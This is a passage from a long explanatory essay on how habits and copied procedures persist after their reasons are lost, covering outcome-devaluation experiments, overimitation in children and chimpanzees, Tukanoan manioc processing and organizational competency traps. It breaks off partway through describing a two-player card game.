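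Nobody in the stocking study had practiced choosing stockings, and the people who defended the wrong photograph had seen the faces for a few seconds. People can therefore confabulate without a compiled procedure. When a skilled person gives a false reason for what she does, we cannot infer that practice erased the true one, because she may never have known it.

To show that practice removes access, researchers would need to find people who could once say what they were doing and why, but lost that ability as they improved. They would also have to rule out ordinary forgetting. The surgeons come closest, since they presumably learned their procedures from explicit instruction, but the researchers who studied them did not test beginners on the same lists. Residents who had just learned to do a colonoscopy might leave out as much.

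The cricothyrotomy figures even count against the idea that practice makes experts leave out decisions when they teach. Campbell and colleagues mention that even expert surgeons do not perform this operation very often. Yet surgeons left out about as many decisions when teaching it as when teaching colonoscopy, which colorectal surgeons do routinely. Surgeons are highly practiced at some parts of the rarer operation, such as making an incision, but not at deciding when and how to open the airway. Ordinary forgetting, or a teacher's belief that some decisions are too obvious to mention, therefore explains these omissions at least as well as practice does.

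The golfers provide better evidence, because the comparison with novices and the test with an unusual putter both connect the missing memories to a practiced stroke. The results also fit Ericsson and Simon's account and Anderson's. When practice removes a step from working memory, as with the geometry student who stopped reciting the postulate, the person has nothing to say aloud at that moment and little to remember afterwards. The person loses the record of carrying out the step on that occasion, but may remember the reason for it for decades, as the commuter remembers the level crossing.

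Compilation could still make people forget the reason indirectly, because they might no longer need to remember it, as with Mary's phone number. If so, an expert who teaches, or who often has to justify decisions to colleagues, should remember the reasons for a procedure much longer than an equally fluent expert who only carries it out. A study could test this by asking surgical residents for the steps of a procedure and the reasons for them every year from their first operation onward, and comparing those who go on to teach with those who don't.

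## Do habits continue when their goal has lost its value?

A surgeon who has forgotten the reason for a step still wants the patient to recover, and the step still helps. But when the father lights the porch for a daughter who lives abroad, his habit no longer serves its purpose. Anderson's theory cannot easily explain this habit, because a compiled rule keeps its immediate goal as a condition. Psychologists test whether actions continue in this way using *outcome devaluation*, in which they make the reward for an action unwanted and see whether the action continues.

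*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure with rats. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, in its home cage without a lever, it either eats its fill of the pellets or eats some and gets lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. Finally, the experimenter returns it to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

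The rat has never received an unwanted pellet for pressing the lever, and no pellets arrive during the test. So if it presses less than a rat that still likes the pellets, it must be combining two things it knows: that pressing brings this food and that it no longer wants it. Psychologists call such behavior *goal-directed*. If it presses just as much, they call the pressing a *habit*, which the lever and its surroundings trigger whether or not the rat wants the food.

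In 1982, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then put some of them off the pellets by pairing the pellets with sickness. Among rats that had earned 100 pellets in training, those put off the food pressed much less than those that still liked it. Among rats that had earned 500, both groups pressed about as much. Anthony Dickinson built on this result in 1985 to argue that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) points out that the effect of long training is not completely reliable, even in rats.

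### How a stored value goes out of date

A rat could ignore its dislike of the food if it never considers what pressing will bring, and instead keeps a single running score of how well pressing has turned out. Theorists call this score a *cached value*. After each press, it changes as follows:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where Q is the stored value of pressing, r is the value of what the press just brought, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Each press moves Q a fraction α of the way toward the latest result.

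Suppose a good pellet is worth 10, α is 0.2 and Q starts at zero. The first press raises Q to 2, the second to 3.6, and by the twentieth it is 9.9. The rat then gets sick in its home cage, so a pellet is now worth −5. Q stays at 9.9, because only a press can change it. A goal-directed rat would calculate the value of pressing from the pellet's current worth, and would get −5 before touching the lever. The table shows how Q changes when a rat that relies on the stored Q starts pressing again.

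| Presses since returning to the lever | Food still liked, none delivered | Food now disliked, none delivered | Food now disliked and delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | −0.1 |

When no food arrives, Q falls equally fast whether or not the rat still likes the pellets, which matches how the overtrained rats behaved. The dislike matters only if pellets arrive, and even then the rat has to earn five bad ones before pressing looks worse than doing nothing. A trained AI model could have a similar weakness if training stored a conclusion that later facts do not change.

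The formula does not explain why the amount of practice matters. A rat that relied only on a cached value would ignore the devaluation as completely after 20 presses as after 500. Many theorists therefore assume that animals can evaluate an action either by its cached value or by the current value of its outcome, and that they shift to the cached value as it becomes more reliable. Others think that a habit is a direct link between a situation and a response, with no cached value, and that rewards strengthen this link much as success strengthens a production in ACT.

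### One day of practice or three

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, adapted the rat experiment for people. Thirty-two volunteers who had fasted for at least six hours lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons to earn M&Ms and corn chips. Each snack had its own abstract image and button. Every second there was a one-in-ten chance that a snack would become available for the next press. Animals form habits faster under this kind of schedule than when food depends on how many times they press.

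Half the volunteers trained for 16 minutes on one day, and the other half trained six times as long over three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and returned to the scanner for a three-minute test without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they were tired of, while the three-day group pressed about equally for both.

When de Wit and colleagues reviewed the field nine years later, this was still the only published experiment in which long practice had made people's actions habitual in this sense. They had tried to produce the effect five times between 2011 and 2016 and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that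 no more shocks would come there. Another experiment used loud noise instead of shocks, and a third used a computer task in which instructions made some rewards worthless. Thirty-three trials is not much practice, but the last two of the five experiments followed Tricomi and colleagues' design.

The largest attempt, *Determining the effects of training duration* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022), involved four laboratories and all three scientists who had run the original study. The team registered its main analysis in advance and tested 306 people in five samples, outside a scanner. No sample showed a significant difference between one day of training and three. On average, people in both groups pressed less for the snack they had just filled up on.

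But a minority accounted for most of the average reduction. Pool and colleagues sorted people by how much they had adjusted and found that 94 had clearly cut back on the unwanted snack, while 212 had changed little or not at all. The unresponsive people made up 68 percent of the briefly trained group and 71 percent of the group trained for longer. Pool and colleagues suggest that a single day was enough for most people to form the habit, which left little room for more practice to have an effect.

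Pool and colleagues also had stress questionnaires from 199 of the participants. Those who reported little anxiety and worry did seem to become more habitual with practice. Anxious people may be less willing to volunteer for a scanner study, which could explain why the original experiment, run in a scanner, found an effect. However, Pool and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and Gera and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a scanner and still found no effect of practice, which counts against this explanation.

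### Did they still want the reward?

People who keep pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it might have reasons other than habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) point out that the participants knew nobody would make them eat what they earned. They might have wanted some M&Ms for later, thought that earning more would count as doing well, or pressed because there was nothing else to do. Some might have stopped eating before they were full, for fear of looking greedy.

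To rule out such reasons, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money as the reward. In their experiment, 107 students pressed keys to earn diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same in cash. After one or three days of training, a message announced that one of the two would now reduce their earnings.

Longer training again did not make people less sensitive to the change. This time 71 of the 107 students clearly adjusted, and most of the others also pressed less for the reward that now cost them money. The less responsive students made up 44 percent of those trained for one day and 23 percent of those trained for three days, the opposite of what habit theory predicts. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that the students with more training knew the task better and were less confused by the announcement. They also found no sign that stress made people more habitual.

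Students who still rated the devalued reward as fairly pleasant changed their behavior less (a correlation of 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalyzed data from Pool and colleagues (0.20) and from Gera and colleagues (0.28). So some people who seemed to be acting out of habit were probably pursuing something they still wanted. But these correlations are weak and leave most of the differences between people unexplained.

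The money experiment has its own weakness. Pressing for a snack you are tired of does you almost no harm, while pressing for the gold loses you money. People in the money experiment therefore had a much better reason to restrain any habit, so holding back does not show that they had none.

A different test also failed to detect habits. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, kept the reward desirable but reversed its relation to the response, so that responding now prevented the reward.

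People may still be able to form habits that outlast their goals. Laboratory practice usually lasts minutes or hours, whereas everyday habits form over weeks or months, with gaps between repetitions and in familiar places. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) makes this argument and reports a training method that did produce habits.

### When people have to hurry

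People may also form habits quickly but suppress them when they have time to think. Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019, in an experiment that *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* summarizes. One group practiced pressing one of four keys for each of four symbols, over 4,000 trials in four days. Another group practiced only until they knew the keys, which took about 40 trials. Both groups then learned that the keys for two symbols had been swapped. With very little time to respond, the highly practiced group pressed the old keys more often than the other group. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the two groups did equally well.

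Several teams have since replicated the main finding that old responses reappear under time pressure. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports a similar effect of practice at longer response times. People who had practiced one set of behaviors for longer were biased toward it when they answered within about half a second to a second, but hardly at all when they took two and a half to three seconds. In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (2026), more training made people slower to abandon an old response when they were short of time.

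These experiments resemble the commuter's detour more than the porch light. The participants still wanted to press the correct key, but the correct key had changed. Researchers need to combine time pressure with devaluation to test whether haste also reveals actions that people have no reason to perform.

Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, ran both kinds of test after the same training. Over six days and 1,440 trials, participants guided a character named Sam in contacting four organizations by phone or bicycle. Two organizations gave Sam a chance to meet people, and the other two gave Sam a chance to be in nature. Then 29 participants learned that Sam was bored with one of these pleasures, so they should stop responding to the organizations that offered it. Another 28 learned that two organizations now wanted to be contacted the other way. Everyone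 had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response and had to make it in time with a beep.

After the way to contact an organization changed, people were more likely to give the old response when they had less time. With the least time, they were right on 64 percent of the changed trials and 89 percent of the unchanged ones. Old responses were 28 percentage points less common with the most time than with the least. Time pressure had no such effect after the reward was devalued. Even with the least time, people correctly held back on about 83 percent of the trials where the reward was unwanted, and they did not hold back more often when they had longer.

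Hurried participants also missed more of the responses they should have made. Since not responding is correct after devaluation, these misses could hide a habit. Rafei and colleagues corrected for this with an index that compares responses for wanted and unwanted rewards. On this index, habitual responding fell only from 0.38 at the shortest time to 0.32 at the longest. On a similar index for the changed contact methods, it fell from 0.50 to 0.10. Everyone had six days of training, so the experiment cannot show what more practice would do.

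Some people who responded for an unwanted reward may have forgotten which reward their response would bring. Participants could match 93 percent of the organizations with their rewards at the start, but only 79 percent after six days. After two people who had ignored the instructions were excluded, those who remembered less were also worse at withholding responses for unwanted rewards. Practice had let them respond correctly without thinking about the reward, and their knowledge of it had faded. In ACT-R, a person's memory of a phone number fades in the same way once they can dial it automatically.

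As of late 2026, there is good evidence that rushed people fall back on practiced responses even when those responses are wrong, but only weak evidence that a few days of practice makes people keep pursuing results they no longer want.

### Stale popcorn

Everyday habits have had years to form, and a 2011 study by David Neal, Wendy Wood and their colleagues tested one of them, eating popcorn at the cinema. They gave people either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who rarely ate popcorn at the movies ate much less if it was stale. People with the habit ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they didn't like the stale popcorn.

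Even people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate less of the stale popcorn when they watched music videos in a meeting room, or when they had to eat with their non-dominant hand in the cinema. Neither change altered their tastes, but both interrupted their usual routine. This suggests that the cinema and the familiar movement had kept them eating, and not simply that they were less fussy about popcorn.

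A cached value explains the moviegoers' eating less easily than the rats' lever pressing, because the rats received no food in the test, while the moviegoers tasted the stale popcorn as they ate. With a learning rate of 0.2, ten mouthfuls would close about 90% of the gap between the stored value of eating and the value of stale popcorn. The rate would have to be far lower for the habit to last through a whole box. At 0.01, thirty mouthfuls would close only about a quarter of the gap. If the rate is not that low, the eating must depend on a direct link between the situation and the response, which a bad taste does little to weaken.

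### When a means becomes an end

People also keep doing things that no longer serve their original purpose because they have come to value them for their own sake. In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport called this the *functional autonomy* of motives. He imagined a man who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for it now that he is a wealthy banker. Similarly, a good workman may insist on doing a job properly even when neither his pay nor anyone's praise depends on it. Allport held that such motives grow out of earlier ones but become independent of them.

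The banker's behavior is goal-directed, and his goal is to sail. He will plan a voyage, pay for it and find another ship if the first one is full. A person with a popcorn habit eats stale popcorn that is in front of them but wouldn't cross town for it. Allport's original article blurred this difference by also giving the example of rats that kept scratching their ears after an irritation had healed. Allport later distinguished such repetition from interests that a person has made their own.

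Critics have objected that some other current reward usually explains the behavior. The banker may enjoy the company on board, the exercise of an old skill, or a few days away from the bank. In that case, his love of the sea still depends on reward, though not the original one. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues raise a similar objection when they suggest that participants were saving snacks for later.

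The formula for cached values partly supports the critics. If an action brings no reward, its stored value shrinks each time it is performed. At a learning rate of 0.2, less than 5 percent would remain after two weeks of daily repetition. An action that lasts for years has therefore either become very insensitive to its results or still brings some reward. But critics can always suggest another reward after the fact. To make the objection testable, they need to name the reward in advance and show that the behavior stops without it.

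The banker's original reason for going to sea is gone, even if the critics are right about him. They dispute only whether he still gets something he wants from it. He does, so he has no reason to stop, whereas the moviegoers would have been better off leaving the popcorn.

The same question applies to the porch light. The father may need only a reminder that his daughter is abroad to leave the light off. Or he may know that she isn't coming and like the house to look as it did when she lived there. Or he may have started to worry about burglars, in which case he would be happy for a timer to turn on the light.

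## Why do people copy steps whose purpose they do not know?

Suppose the father with the porch light sells his house and tells the buyer only that the light goes on when it is dark and the drive is empty. The buyer can follow this rule as well as the father did. The father might stop if someone reminded him that his daughter lives abroad, but the buyer never knew about her and has no reason to stop.

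A person who copies a procedure never learned the reasons for it, unlike someone who reasoned first and practiced later. Surgeons could recall many of the steps they had left out once an interviewer prompted them, but prompting cannot recover a reason that a person never learned. A copier has to ask someone or infer the reason from the procedure, and for some customs there may be nobody to ask, because nobody ever worked out why they help. New employees who pick up a firm's routines are often in this position, and AI models trained only on another model's answers are in roughly the same one.

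### A stick in the wrong hole

Psychologists study such copying by including steps that visibly do nothing. *Overimitation* means copying a model's visibly unnecessary actions along with the useful ones.

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) describes an experiment in which a human demonstrator showed 12 young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary how to get food out of a box. She removed a bolt from the top of the box and poked a stick into the hole beneath it. She then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out the food. The steps at the top were useless because a barrier inside the box kept the stick away from the food. The chimpanzees could see this when the box was transparent but not when it was opaque.

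Horner and Whiten then gave the same task to 16 children aged three and four, with a sticker as the reward. The table gives the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless hole.

| | Opaque box first | Then clear box | Clear box first | Then opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 59% | 6% | 0% | 8% |
| Children | 71% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step, poking a stick into the top hole, when the box was opaque. They mostly dropped it when the box was clear and they could see that it did nothing. Those that began with the clear box went on ignoring the top hole when they got the opaque one. The children copied the step in every condition.

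In a pilot study, children told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. In the main study she therefore told them they could do whatever they thought necessary and left the room, but some may still have thought they were meant to copy. The chimpanzees were also watching another species, which could have made them less inclined to copy. However, a later review of the evidence on apes, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, supports the difference between children and chimpanzees. It found no sign that apes copy actions they can see are irrelevant.

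People copy useless actions even when they do not know they are in an experiment. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. As someone approached, an accomplice posing as a visitor opened it with a mixture of useful and useless actions. Most of the children and most of the adults who saw this copied every useless action.

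### "Silly and extra"

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to stop children from copying unnecessary steps. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot such steps. The experimenter would tap a jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur, then praise the child for saying that he hadn't needed the feather. Right afterwards, he included another unnecessary step while taking a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, then left the child alone to get it out "however you want."

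The children often copied the useless step, and those who had done best in training copied it as often as the rest. Children of the same age who had not watched the adult seldom touched the useless parts. Children understood the objects well enough without a demonstration, and watching one made them less efficient, much as practice makes people worse at the extinction problem.

Lyons and colleagues also told children that the study was over, then asked them to check quickly whether an assistant had put the turtles back. On two of the three objects, the children did not copy significantly less than before. The researchers then warned 29 children that the adult might do something "silly and extra" and told them to leave it out. They still copied about as often as unwarned children. But only about 15 warned children tried each object, so the study may have been too small to detect a moderate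 reduction.

The children did not copy everything. When the adult needlessly turned a metal basket by an awkward handle, 78 percent of the children who copied the turn found an easier way to do it. They seem to have treated the turn as part of the job, but not the adult's way of doing it.

### Mistake, friendliness or rule?

Lyons and colleagues think that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions on a new object to be causally necessary. Others think that children copy to be like the adult or to please them, or because they take the whole sequence to be the proper way to do the task. These explanations make different predictions. A child who wrongly believes that a step is necessary should stop copying it after seeing that it does nothing. If a child wants to please the adult, their copying should depend on who the adult is and whether they are present. A child who takes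 the sequence as a rule should object when someone else breaks it.

Lyons and colleagues tested their view with an object in two halves. The adult did something useless to one half and took a toy turtle from the other. Children copied the useless action much more often when a connector joined the halves than when there was a gap between them. Even infants expect that one object can't move another without touching it, so the gap should have kept children from thinking the useless action helped free the turtle. Children who copied only to please the adult would have had no reason to copy less when there was a gap.

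But mistaken beliefs cannot be the whole explanation. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues (2019) reviewed 54 studies in *‘Over-imitation’*. In some, children copied useless actions that the adult performed after getting the reward. In others, they copied actions on unconnected objects when the adult stayed in the room. In one study of children aged five to eight, those who copied a useless action were more likely than the others to call it silly afterwards. Kenward and colleagues asked five-year-olds why they were going to perform a useless step, and many said they didn't know, although they could explain the useful step.

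Some evidence suggests that people copy because they wish to please. In one experiment, two adults opened a box, one with useless steps and one without. One adult then left, and children tended to copy whichever adult had stayed. But the zoo visitors copied a stranger who had not spoken to them. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* likewise reports that children copied kind and unkind models equally, and preferred the kind ones only once they knew of more than one way to do the task.

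Children's reactions to others are evidence that they learn a rule. They protest when a puppet leaves out the useless step, and some call this "incorrect." They protest more if the adult has presented the task as a customary activity than if the adult has presented it as a way to get a result. They are also less likely to copy a useless step if it would destroy something valuable belonging to the experimenter, so a more important rule can override this one.

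Hoehl and colleagues conclude that children have several motives and that the situation determines which one they act on. This account fits the results better than any single explanation, but it makes it harder to predict what a child will do in a new situation. Speidel, Zimmermann and Green (2021) found that older preschoolers overimitate more than younger ones, and according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do. If causal confusion explained the copying, adults should copy less, because they know more about how boxes work.

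It is less clear how long the copying lasts. In 2015, McGuigan and Robertson also told children that the experiment was over, and these children switched to the efficient method. In *Irrelevant-action imitation is short-term and contextual* (2020), Kline, Gervais and colleagues base that conclusion on two populations that psychologists seldom study. *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation* advises against drawing general conclusions because tasks and scoring differ so much between laboratories.

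The explanations also differ on whether the child is making a mistake. A child who copies useless steps because of a false belief about the box is wasting effort and should want to know it, but one who taps the box because that is how people do it has done what she set out to do and doesn't need a lesson in how it works. In one of Hoehl's earlier experiments, five-year-olds learned a method with useless steps from a friendly adult and then watched a second adult succeed without those steps. The children dropped the steps if the second adult had spoken to them but kept them if that adult was a stranger who ignored them, even though the evidence about the box was the same in both cases.

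### Manioc

Psychologists invent useless steps for their experiments, but many customs contain steps that look just as pointless and matter a great deal. In a chapter that the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* quotes at length, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses manioc, also called cassava, as his main example. Bitter varieties of this root release cyanide when eaten. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fiber. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the starch and fiber for two more days before baking them. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

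Boiling manioc alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but it leaves enough cyanide to cause goiter, paralysis of the legs and other illnesses in people who eat it for years. Henrich imagines a mother who concludes that the procedure is meant to remove the bitterness and tries leaving out steps. The food tastes fine and she has more time for her children. Years later her family falls ill, and she has no obvious reason to blame the manioc.

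Her reasoning is sound, but she starts from the wrong goal. She can't learn the right one by observation, because the full procedure prevents the disease and she has hardly ever seen anyone who has it. Henrich calls such steps *causally opaque*, meaning that a person cannot readily infer what they do. He argues that nobody designs such procedures and that they develop over many generations as people copy healthier and more successful neighbors. Natural selection would then have favored people who trusted inherited practices over their own judgment.

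In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin doubt that the Tukanoans need so much faith. The laborious early steps remove most of the cyanide, and anyone can notice that the food is less bitter and doesn't make people sick at once. Only the final wait has a hidden benefit, and it takes time but little effort. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the original research on Tukanoan manioc, whether waiting changes the taste. She replied that waiting gives the bread a slight sourdough flavor and a better texture, and that people often remark on how well a woman makes it.

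If so, people have a reason for every step, although they do the last one for taste rather than safety. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may have acquired the taste for sour bread by eating what custom gave them, and suggest testing this by offering both kinds of bread to people from other cultures. Wherever the taste came from, it would protect the Tukanoans only as long as making the bread sour required a long enough wait. A cook who found a quicker way to make it sour could lose the protection without noticing.

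A reader of Mercier and Morin's essay replied with a case that the physician Hans Rosling described. In Mozambique in 1981, after a terrible harvest, the government was paying record prices for processed cassava. Farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate the roots straight from the field, and some became paralyzed. According to Rosling, everyone knew that cassava needs three days of processing, but no one had heard of anyone being poisoned. That may have made the rule easier to break when they were hungry. Mercier answered that raw cassava probably causes acute symptoms, so the case is weak evidence about the hidden benefit of the last processing steps.

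### Faster wheels, same understanding

Henrich's account requires that a technique can improve without anyone understanding it better. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this with French university students and a wheel that rolled down a one-meter track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide in or out. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and whether its center of mass started in a position that helped it get moving.

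The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and the next student then saw the last two settings and their speeds. Each student's pay depended on their own results and those of the next student. After their attempts, the students took a ten-question test, predicting each time which of two wheels would be faster.

Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 124 meters an hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth. The descent time fell from about 29 seconds to 25, and the best possible time was about 23. Test scores did not rise, averaging 4.6 for the first students and 4.5 for the last.

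In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, six received one that mentioned both factors and 18 received one that mentioned neither. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels. A partial explanation can therefore narrow people's search for solutions, much as a practiced method does.

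Success may have limited understanding, because students late in a chain started with good wheels and had few chances to see what a bad one does. Similarly, Tukanoan children seldom see a case of poisoning.

The experiment shows that a technique can improve without people understanding it better, but it gave copiers a great advantage. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, selectively copying successful solutions is enough to improve a technique, but people have to know which solutions succeed. Copiers in the experiment learned the speed of every wheel within half a minute, whereas a manioc cook would wait years to find out what works.

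Derex and colleagues note that the students also had useful intuitions from the beginning, since they favored positions that give the wheel a good start rather than trying settings at random. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* adds that participants in such studies had learned basic physics at school and could form ideas about how the wheel worked. It also objects that the task has little in common with making a bow and hunting with it alongside others. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* points out that another study with the same kind of task found that understanding did help people improve the wheel.

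Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied this question among the Hadza of Tanzania, who depend on bows to hunt for food. Harris wanted to know what role causal knowledge plays in making the bows, according to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021). Improving one feature of a bow usually makes another worse. The researchers asked skilled bow makers about these trade-offs, compared their answers with engineering research, and found that the bow makers understood them only partially. In GPS Daily's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology*, Harris says that complete understanding is not necessary, but that bow makers were more likely to have causal knowledge of some key aspects of the technology.

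Like the surgeons, the bow makers probably know more than they mentioned. But a bow maker who can explain a feature may have learned it from someone who could not. Henrich points out that people often use a technique before they work out why it succeeds, as engineers did with the steam engine.

### Which steps can go?

Copying steps without knowing their purpose can preserve solutions that no single person could have found. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Henrich's book retells his stories of European explorers who were stranded in unfamiliar country and starved where food was plentiful, because they lacked the local people's inherited knowledge. Henrich even thinks that understanding a practice can do harm. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and use the cracks as a map of where to hunt. The cracks would have sent them to more or less random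 places, so the caribou could not learn which places to avoid. Hunters who realized that the bone predicted nothing would probably have gone back to their favorite spots. This explanation of why the custom lasted is a conjecture, but it illustrates how people can have a false reason for a useful practice.

People who imitate a successful neighbor copy everything the neighbor does, so useless steps can persist and spread along with useful ones. Hoehl and colleagues mention the cargo cults of Melanesia, whose members built wooden planes and radio stations and drilled with wooden bayonets, hoping to receive the goods that Europeans received.

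A useful step can also become useless without anyone noticing. Some varieties of manioc contain so little cyanide that people usually just boil them. A family that switched to one of these but kept up the old procedure would stay healthy, which would seem to prove that the procedure works. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that copying without understanding works while the situation stays the same, but that people often need to know the reason for a technique to adapt it when the situation changes.

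Someone who doesn't know what a step is for may still be right to keep it. It is worth keeping if

p · L > c,

where p is the probability that the step still does something, L is the loss from leaving it out if it does, and c is its cost. As an invented example, suppose a step takes 100 hours a year, and leaving out a step that matters costs the equivalent of 10,000 hours a year in illness. The step is then worth keeping if there is more than a 1 percent chance that it matters. A family with 20 such steps, each with a 5 percent chance of mattering, should keep them all, although on average 19 of them do nothing. So useless steps can survive among sensible people, and the waste comes from not knowing which step is the exception.

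A copier could test whether a step is needed by leaving it out and waiting, but the trial has to last longer than the harm takes to appear. Comparing families who skip the step with similar families who don't would be safer for the copier, but it is impossible if everyone copies faithfully. If someone remembers what the step was meant to prevent, and under what conditions, the copier can check whether those conditions still hold. The manioc cook would need to know that the danger is cyanide and how much of it her variety contains.

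She could also measure something that changes sooner than the disease does. Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide left after each stage of processing, which shows within days what a step contributes.

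## Why do organizations keep routines whose reasons have gone?

A company can write down why it adopted a procedure, but it often keeps the procedure and loses the explanation. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) uses the word *routines* for an organization's rules, procedures, conventions, strategies and technologies, together with the beliefs that support them. In its account, organizations learn by drawing conclusions from their past and turning these into routines. People who join later learn the routines through training and imitation, without learning the history behind them.

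Suppose a warehouse starts requiring two signatures on large orders after someone forges an order. Ten years later, everyone who remembers the forgery has left, and the orders arrive through a secure electronic system. New clerks still print them out and collect two signatures, because that is how they learned the job.

Levitt and March point out that recording experience costs money, so organizations leave much of it unrecorded. Organizations also recall routines they use often more easily than old knowledge they never use. The clerks collect signatures every day, so they remember the signature rule more readily than the general aim of making sure orders are genuine.

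### The competency trap

An organization may know of a better method and still reject it. Levitt and March describe a *competency trap*, in which an inferior method works well because people have practiced it. They therefore keep using it and never become skilled enough at a superior method to benefit from it.

Practice can make a very large difference. Research on aircraft production from the 1930s and the Second World War found that the labor cost of an airframe fell roughly as

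Cₙ = C₁ · n⁻ᵃ,

where C₁ is the labor cost of the first airframe, Cₙ that of the nth, and a is how fast the factory learns. If a is 0.32, for example, each doubling of total output cuts the cost by about 20 percent, and the thousandth airframe costs 89 percent less than the first. Now suppose someone invents a way of building airframes that takes half the labor when both methods are new. Its first airframe would still cost more than four times as much as the thousandth built the old way, and the factory would have to build about 115 before the new method caught up.

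A simpler example shows when switching is worthwhile. Suppose an old method yields 10 units per use and has stopped improving. A new one yields 6 on the first use and 1 more on each later use, until it levels off at 15 on the tenth.

| Number of uses | 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method pays on this use | 6 | 9 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Total so far, new method | 6 | 30 | 40 | 90 | 105 | 255 |
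| Total so far, old method | 10 | 40 | 50 | 90 | 100 | 200 |

Someone who always picks the method that currently pays more will never switch, because 6 is less than 10. A short trial doesn't help either. After four uses the new method has done worse every time and has cost the organization 10 units. For up to ten uses, switching pays if

6T + T(T − 1)/2 > 10T,

where T is the number of uses. This works out to T > 9, so an organization that expects to use the method ten times or more should switch.

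In practice, nobody knows in advance how much a new method will improve. Suppose some new methods improve as in the table, others stay at 6, and an organization can tell which kind it has after two uses. Over 100 uses, the organization gains 455 units from a method that improves, and it loses 8 units on one that doesn't before giving it up. Trying new methods would produce a net gain on average even if only one in fifty improved, although the other 49 trials would look like a waste.

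In 1991, March described this as a conflict between *exploitation*, getting more out of what an organization already does well, and *exploration*, trying things whose value it doesn't yet know. Exploitation usually brings results sooner and more reliably, so organizations that learn from experience tend to explore too little.

Levitt and March add that people are less likely to fall into the trap if they learn the new method quickly or if it is far better than the old one. If the new method gained 3 units with each use, for instance, it would make up for the initial loss by the fourth use. Their examples of inferior technologies that may have survived this way are the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline engine. The keyboard example is disputed. In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that there was little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout is superior.

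People in a competency trap may remember why they use the old method. The better method gives them worse results at first because they need practice with it. In the water-jar experiments, by contrast, the short method takes one subtraction and needs no practice.

### Water jars for two

Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan invented a card game to study how routines form between people. Egidi (1994) gives the full rules in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*. Two players use six cards: the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts and of clubs. Each player holds one card. Of the other four, one lies in a position called the target, one lies face up beside it, and two lie face down. The players win a hand by getting the 2 of hearts into the target.

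On each turn, a player either exchanges the card in their hand for one on the table or passes. The Colorkeeper may exchange with the target only if the target's color stays the same, and the Numberkeeper only if its number does. The players can't tell each other their plans or see each other's cards, and the pair earns more by finishing sooner.

If the 4 of clubs is in the target, there are two short routes to the 2 of hearts. The Colorkeeper can replace the 4 of clubs with the 2 of clubs, and the Numberkeeper can then replace that with the 2 of hearts. Or the Numberkeeper can put down the 4 of hearts, and the Colorkeeper can then replace it with the 2 of hearts. Which route is quicker depends on where the cards are.

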